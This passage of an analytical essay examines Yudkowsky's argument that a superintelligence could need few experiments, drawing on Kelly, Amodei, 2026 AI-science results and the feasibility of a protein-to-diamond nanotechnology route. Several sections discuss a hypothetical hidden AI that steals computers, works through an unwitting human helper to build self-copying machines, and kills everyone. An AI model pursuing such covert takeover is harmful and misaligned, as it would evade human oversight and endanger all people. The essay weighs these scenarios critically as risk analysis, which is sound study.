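Suppose a drug starts to work at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows whether a given dose is enough. A scientist who chooses the doses can test 500 first, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow it to less than one milligram, because 2^10 is 1,024. If a scientist has only *n* old records of randomly chosen doses, the nearest one on either side of the threshold is typically about 1,000/*n* milligrams away, so the same precision takes about 1,000 records. To be a thousand times more precise, the first scientist needs ten more tests, while the second needs about a million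 records in total.

This is a strong reason to prefer a few well-chosen experiments to any amount of thinking about old data. It partly supports Yudkowsky, because a brilliant experimenter could need far fewer tests than people use. But it also counts against him, because an AI that only read existing databases would give up its greatest advantage. The footnote also repeats his point that people waste much of the evidence they have, but that does not remove the gap between a learner that chooses its experiments and one that only reads existing data.

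The ten tests also have to happen in order, since each depends on the last result. If each test takes a week, they take ten weeks. Testing 999 evenly spaced doses at once takes one week. Two rounds of 31 doses take two weeks and 62 tests. The first round divides the range into 32 parts, and the second divides the part that contains the answer into 32 again, which is as precise as dividing the whole range into 1,024. More money and laboratory space can therefore save a lot of time, but anyone who doesn't already know the answer still needs at least one round.

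Some questions have no such shortcut. If a drug did something strange only within an unknown band one milligram wide, results from doses outside the band would not help locate it. Finding it could take nearly 1,000 tests, however clever the person choosing them.

### Kelly, Amodei and their critics

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea that thinking can replace experiments in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He writes that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything written about them, because most of the necessary data do not exist yet. He adds that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. Simulations can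 run fast, but people have to test them against real processes at the speed those processes occur. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

Kelly is right about the missing data, but he goes too far when he says that thinking about old data yields nothing. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson, who did no medical experiments, noticed that one set of papers described how fish oil changes the blood and another described problems with the same properties of the blood in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. The trial was still necessary, but Kelly himself expects something close to this combination of thinking and testing, since he accepts that AI would speed up discovery, perhaps a great deal.

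Dario Amodei makes a more careful version of the case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and once worked as a biologist. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, extra pilots add little. He thinks extra intelligence likewise adds less and less when something else is the limit. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and the laws of physics.

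Amodei still guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AIs that are smarter than Nobel laureates and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one great discovery a year, usually a new tool, and that scientists could have made many of these discoveries earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

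Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the first is at least as fast on average. So he doubts that anyone could skip the delay at the start, because experiments and new hardware need a certain "irreducible" number of attempts, one after another. Millions of geniuses can work on different problems at once, but that does little to shorten any single series of attempts.

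The COVID-19 vaccines show how long such a chain can take even when the thinking is nearly instant. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Infinitely fast design would have saved two days out of about 340. But biology imposed only part of that delay. The main trial waited for volunteers to catch the virus in everyday life, and researchers could have got an answer sooner by infecting them on purpose. Amodei is describing an AI that respects limits on experiments like that, and he says that one that did not would take the discussion back to AI's dangers. Yudkowsky is worried about that second kind of AI, which would not need regulatory approval or safe products.

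People who share Yudkowsky's outlook also complain that Amodei's picture leaves out real superintelligence. Amodei keeps the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he turns to the risks. The critics argue that a far better mind might need two attempts where a crowd of Nobel laureates might need ten, so the number of attempts that humans need is a poor guide. They are right that a limit estimated for geniuses need not hold for something well beyond them. Their argument is weaker when they add that experiments are mostly a convenience because the laws of physics are short and nearly known. Those laws do not specify which molecules evolution happened to put in a human liver, so someone has to look. The disagreement is then about how many observations are enough, which neither side has measured.

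### What research in 2026 shows

Mathematics has gone much as Yudkowsky's analysis would suggest. AI settled several major open problems in 2026, including one of the Millennium Prize problems. Theoretical physics is moving in the same direction. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation that had looked out of reach because of its size. Claude did it within about a month. The calculation concerns how particles scatter in a simplified theory that does not describe real particles, so it needed no accelerator. Faster thought is already speeding up theoretical work in particle physics, but physicists still need colliders for the rest.

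Results in biology are more mixed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced in September that Claude had found a previously unknown group of enzymes in existing DNA data, next to repeated sequences that resemble CRISPR's. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they worked nearly 20,000 hours, about as many as a person working full-time does in ten years. This is a real example of MIRI's first method, since the data already existed. But *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that the company did not know what the system does, and its function was still unknown in early October. Anthropic has built its own laboratory to test such finds.

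Credit for the find is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the episode is weaker evidence of what AI can find alone, though the speed of the search would still be impressive.

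Surveys suggest that testing is falling behind ideas more widely. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Hall also quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who says automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

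These are self-reports from online panels that may have attracted keen users of AI. A longer backlog could also mean only that AI has made mediocre ideas easy to produce. And choosing which of a thousand ideas to test takes thought too. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with the competing hypotheses and help design a better next experiment. The backlog is therefore good evidence about present AI in present laboratories, but much weaker evidence about a mind that could immediately tell which 990 of those thousand ideas were not worth testing.

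In *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), economists at Anthropic estimate the limit on how much AI could speed up research. In their model, current AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). By the shopping formula, removing 38% of the hours makes the work 1.6 times faster, and removing 52% makes it 2.1 times faster. The model's own figure for statistics and computer science is about two. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) explains that if AI did every step that is not physical, output in those fields would rise by at most 15 or 16 times. It adds that the economists present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. A sixteenfold limit means that about 6% of the work stays at its old speed. The limit would be lower in fields such as biology and chemistry, where more of the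 work is physical.

Few AI-run laboratories publish how many experiments they used, a figure this debate needs. One exception is a joint project of OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which reported in February 2026 that the model GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40%. It tried more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. Later models do better in narrower tasks, and Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed working binders for 14 of 15 target proteins, though most of its individual designs failed. GPT-5 was far from a superintelligence, and robots made extra mixtures easy to test, so 36,000 is not the minimum number needed. The six rounds matter more for Yudkowsky's question, because the robots could test thousands of mixtures at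 once but each new round had to wait for the results of the last.

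## The proposed route from protein folding to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's best-known example of how a superintelligence could gain physical power is the route from mail-order proteins to molecular nanotechnology. The number of rounds matters just as much in this example. He has described the route several times since 2008, with different endings.

In *That Alien Message*, the trapped humans read the aliens' physics papers before they try anything, and learn "far more from their experiments than they had". In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computers before it turns to proteins, and it uses nanotechnology to make faster processors. He noted that such an AI could be good or bad for people, depending on its goals. In item 2 of the 2022 list, the AI's machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone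 at the same moment.

| Step | 2008 | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict protein shapes | Takes about a century of the humans' own time | The AI manages it after improving itself | AlphaFold 2 has answered the doubters |
| Design proteins that work | Engineering in simulation | Custom proteins | Custom proteins |
| Assemble them into machines | First-stage nanomachines | Better versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins | A first-stage "nanofactory" |
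| Build stronger machines | Second and third stages | Molecular nanotechnology | "Diamondoid bacteria", made of diamond-like material |
| Failed attempts | None | None | None |

Yudkowsky once guessed that all this might take about a week from the moment the AI could solve protein folding.

*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to the list on the forum LessWrong, helps explain why an AI would want such machines. Even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, ships and power stations, and computer chips depend on far more. An AI that killed everyone without replacing this supply chain would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. Machines that build themselves from air and sunlight could replace the supply chain within days or weeks, while a robot workforce might take decades.

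### What the "lower bound" requires

Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology plan a lower bound because if a superintelligence found a better plan, it would use that instead, and anyone the nanotechnology plan could defeat would still lose. He bases the bound on published calculations of what nanotechnology could do. The best known are by the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* used deliberately cautious assumptions.

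But Drexler's calculations are about what finished machines could do, and much less about how hard it would be to build the first one. Yudkowsky's lower bound depends on both. Even if critics showed that the protein route fails, people might still lose, since the AI might find another route, though Yudkowsky would then have to argue for that route on its own merits.

Item 11 of the 2022 list explains why the AI would have to succeed in so few attempts. AI systems usually learn by failing many times, but Yudkowsky argues that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would cost too much. An AI that can build it must therefore apply what it learned on cheaper tasks to something quite new. His usual example of a task this hard is destroying all the world's AI chips, and he adds that nobody gets 1,000 failed tries at that because people would notice.

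This comes close to requiring one-shot design, meaning one that works when first built. Taken literally, item 11 rules out thousands of failures but not twenty. The secrecy in item 2 lowers the number of tolerable failures further, because each one means another order and another favour from a human helper who might start asking questions.

### What AlphaFold 2 settled

Yudkowsky recalls early critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. The worry was reasonable. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions, the chain has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked a billion billion shapes a second would need about a trillion times the age of the universe to check them all. Many real proteins fold in under a second, so they must reach their final shape without trying every possibility,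 but nobody had found a reliable way to compute that shape.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein shapes in the field's main blind test about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It ran on ordinary AI hardware, which settled the argument about computing power in Yudkowsky's favour. The result also exceeded his expectations. In a 2023 comment that is apparently his, he says he had thought structure prediction was the hardest step of the route. He had argued only that a superintelligence could predict the structures of specially chosen proteins that fold in unusually predictable ways, but an AI far below superintelligence did so for most natural proteins.

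AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that people had measured over half a century. Measuring them again would cost $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. The program also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, so it draws on a record of which mutations living things have survived. Its success shows how much more can be learned from old experiments, but it isn't evidence that thought can replace them. The 2023 comment itself describes AlphaFold's method as brute statistical force applied to an existing database.

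*Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold could not handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that attach to them. That objection is outdated, because AlphaFold 3 predicted both in 2024. But it still mostly predicts static shapes, which don't show how the parts of a molecular machine would move.

### Designing proteins that work the first time

A protein with the right shape may still not do its job. The best figures are for binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. In 2022, researchers using a leading method tested tens of thousands of designs per target, and usually far fewer than 1% worked. In 2025, a team led from the Swiss institute EPFL published BindCraft, a program whose designs worked between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the target, and 46% on average. The paper's title includes the phrase "one-shot design". The company Chai Discovery reported the same year that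 it had found working antibodies, which are harder to design, for half of 52 targets while testing at most 20 designs for each. The results for Claude's binders were also mixed.

These results strongly support the second step, since the number of tests per target fell from tens of thousands to a few dozen or fewer in about three years. They also support Yudkowsky's old point about choosing easy cases, because BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2 to find designs whose shape it can predict with confidence. However, sticking to a target is a simple job compared with that of a machine, which needs many parts that all work.

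Suppose a machine has ten parts and each has a 46% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten work is 0.46^10, or about 1 in 2,400. The designer could instead order ten versions of each part. The chance that at least one version of a given part works is then 1 − 0.54^10, or 99.8%. The chance of a full working set is about 98%, so a single order could be enough even though most designs fail.

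In the comments on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a critical post from 2023, one defender of Yudkowsky similarly suggests that a superintelligence would build in many alternatives, most of which could fail without harm. But someone would have to find the versions that work, or the design would have to work despite the broken ones floating around. The argument also assumes that the failures are unrelated. If the AI has misunderstood how such parts behave together, all the versions could fail for the same reason.

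### Living cells as proof that such machines are possible

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book, MIRI answers people who find self-copying microscopic factories absurd by pointing out that algae already are such factories. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes read genetic instructions and build whatever protein those instructions specify. Proteins can in turn make things that are not protein, such as bone and wood.

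MIRI then argues that a good designer could do better than evolution. Evolution has no foresight and is poor at producing changes that help only when they happen together. If an improvement needs five genes and each is present in 10% of a population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. This is why a giraffe's nerve from brain to throat runs down the neck and back up, about fifteen feet, whereas an engineer would reroute it.

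The algae prove that physics permits machines of this kind, but not that anyone could design one without trials, since evolution ran trials for billions of years. MIRI makes the same distinction. It says that early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build what physics permits, but its "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because the problem seems to be mostly one of thinking.

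Attempts to redesign living things have been less encouraging. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism that can grow by itself in a laboratory. Their first design, based on what biologists knew about which genes matter, did not produce a living cell. They needed three cycles of designing, building and testing, and still did not know what 149 of the genes did. A superintelligence would surely have read the earlier literature more carefully, but the function of some of those genes may not have been in it.

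AI has since made some progress. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI to write complete genomes for small viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of about 300 worked. That is impressive for a genome of around eleven genes, and a success rate of about 5% is no obstacle to anyone who can test 300 at once. But the AI had learned from thousands of natural viruses and stayed fairly close to one of them. In 2022, researchers at the University of Washington designed something closer to a machine that nature never made, a set of protein axles and rings. The parts fitted together and could take up different rotational positions, but they had no motor to turn them in a chosen direction.

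*Making Nanobots* accepts that engineers can sometimes build a complex machine correctly on the first try. A good engineer can design a circuit board that works at once because its chips behave exactly as their makers specify, but nobody has a catalogue of well-tested parts for nanomachines. The post also argues that an AI using living cells instead would need a lot of research to get them to communicate with each other and with the AI. Its author expects people to be able to delay the first nanomachines by years if they want to.

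*Contra EY* predicts at least 30 years, based on how long human inventions took. It cites 27 years from the start of the Wright brothers' work to mass-produced aircraft and 63 years from an early submarine to the first one that sank a warship. These examples are weak evidence about a superintelligence. As one commenter pointed out, inventors neglected submarines for long periods, and many inventions had to wait for better materials. The objection about missing parts is much stronger than the 30-year estimate.

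### From proteins to diamond

In Yudkowsky's proposed route, the protein machines would build other machines from stronger materials. According to MIRI, the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. Machines made of stronger materials could far outperform biology. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that an artificial blood cell, built as a tiny diamond or sapphire pressure tank, could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural blood cells. Nobody has built one, and MIRI grants that the exact design might not work.

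The calculation depends on mechanosynthesis, building things by mechanically guiding molecules into place instead of letting them collide at random. In 2023, titotal, who also criticized the falling apple example, looked into the history of this research. Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had led a project to make diamond structures this way. They hoped to have working prototypes and large-scale assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

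One of their papers simulated the most basic step, in which a tool puts two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and lets go. At this scale the tool can hold the atoms only by bonding to them, so pulling it away tended to pull the atoms off again. The better of two tools failed four times out of five. Two tools that touched could also fuse. In a later simulation by the same researchers, the better tool worked every time, but titotal doubted that result.

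The laboratory work stalled even earlier. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of its surface. Without clear images, his team could not have told whether they had placed an atom correctly. They switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and had more success. titotal concluded that at the current pace such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

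This is good evidence that the fourth step is hard and that calculations had missed practical problems. But it comes from work on one material by a small, poorly funded group with a single experimental team. titotal was over 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, and gave the diamond version at most a 10% chance. Yudkowsky has mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now prefers "covalently bonded", meaning that strong chemical bonds hold the machine together. titotal replied that every bacterium is full of such bonds. The new term makes the claim easier to defend but much vaguer, so it's harder to check whether any particular machine could work.

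In the debate that followed, one commenter guessed that a million superintelligences with a cooperative nation to help them would have about a 50% chance of inventing such machines within a few years. titotal thought they would need too many experiments. The commenter's guess assumes access to a nation's laboratories, whereas the hidden AI in the 2022 list has only mail-order proteins and one unwitting helper.

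### The cost of simulation

An AI could avoid experiments if it could simulate the machines accurately enough. Physicists know the relevant laws, but the equations are too hard to solve exactly for more than a few particles. In the standard high-accuracy method of quantum chemistry, the computation required grows as the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size multiplies it by 128. A computer a million times faster could handle a molecule only about seven times larger in the same time.

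Chemists usually use a faster approximation called density functional theory (DFT). Its computing time typically grows as the cube of the size of the system, so doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. DFT's errors can be larger than the energy differences that decide whether a reaction happens. Simple versions also miss the weak attractions between molecules that nanomachines would depend on, though newer versions include corrections for them.

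The founder of a nanotechnology company argued on LessWrong that trying to design diamond machines without experiments is hopeless. Researchers normally improve fast approximations by comparing them with experimental results. Protein researchers had an archive of measured structures to check against, but none exists for such machines. An AI could invent many approximations that fit everything known but gave different predictions for the new machines, and it couldn't tell which was right. Opponents replied that a superintelligence could find patterns people have missed in existing data, or use only designs that all the approximations predict will work.

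Some evidence supports these replies. In 2013, German chemists applied a close approximation of the seventh-power method to a whole small protein of 644 atoms, which was possible because distant electrons barely affect each other. They calculated the energy of a single frozen shape, while simulating movement requires an enormous number of such calculations. Machine learning is now speeding these up too. In 2025, Meta and its partners released OMol25, a dataset of more than 100 million DFT calculations that took six billion processor-hours. Models trained on such data can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster, but they also reproduce DFT's errors.

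Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, deals with that problem more directly. It was trained on very accurate calculations on small molecules to correct DFT, and the training examples didn't each require a new experiment. On one standard test with small molecules, its errors fell within the margin that chemists consider good enough to predict reactions. This is the best current evidence that an AI could create some of the missing data by computing it, and it supports the hope of designing machines with few trials. Laboratory experiments are still needed to find out whether such a model stays accurate for strained, unusual structures on a diamond surface.

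The difficulty also depends on which part of the machine the AI simulates. Simulating a tool as it makes or breaks a chemical bond takes the most computation. Stiff gears and rods that only push on each other take much less, as the company founder agreed. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an essay from 2024 or later, Drexler says that existing software can easily model the machinery. He describes machines that hold reactive molecules in the right position and let ordinary chemistry form the bonds, and he rejects the picture of tiny fingers that pick up single atoms.

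### Drexler's view and the wider argument

Drexler proposed protein design as a path to nanotechnology in 1981, so he is a natural ally for Yudkowsky. He now writes that AI has removed an obstacle that held up the field for 40 years, which supports the first two steps of the route. He also expects design to be the main limit, with AI setting the pace, and so agrees with Yudkowsky about what matters most. But he says that the chain of developments still needed "remains long", running from engineering with proteins through several further generations of materials and devices, and he gives no reason to think that an AI could finish it in a week.

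MIRI says that its wider case does not depend on any of this. The takeover story in the 2025 book does not assume that the AI can build things atom by atom, and MIRI thinks people would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology existed. Both critical posts partly agree, accepting that there are easier ways to kill most people, but they add that those ways would leave the AI without anyone to run its power stations and chip factories. An AI without nanotechnology would need people until it had enough robots to replace them.
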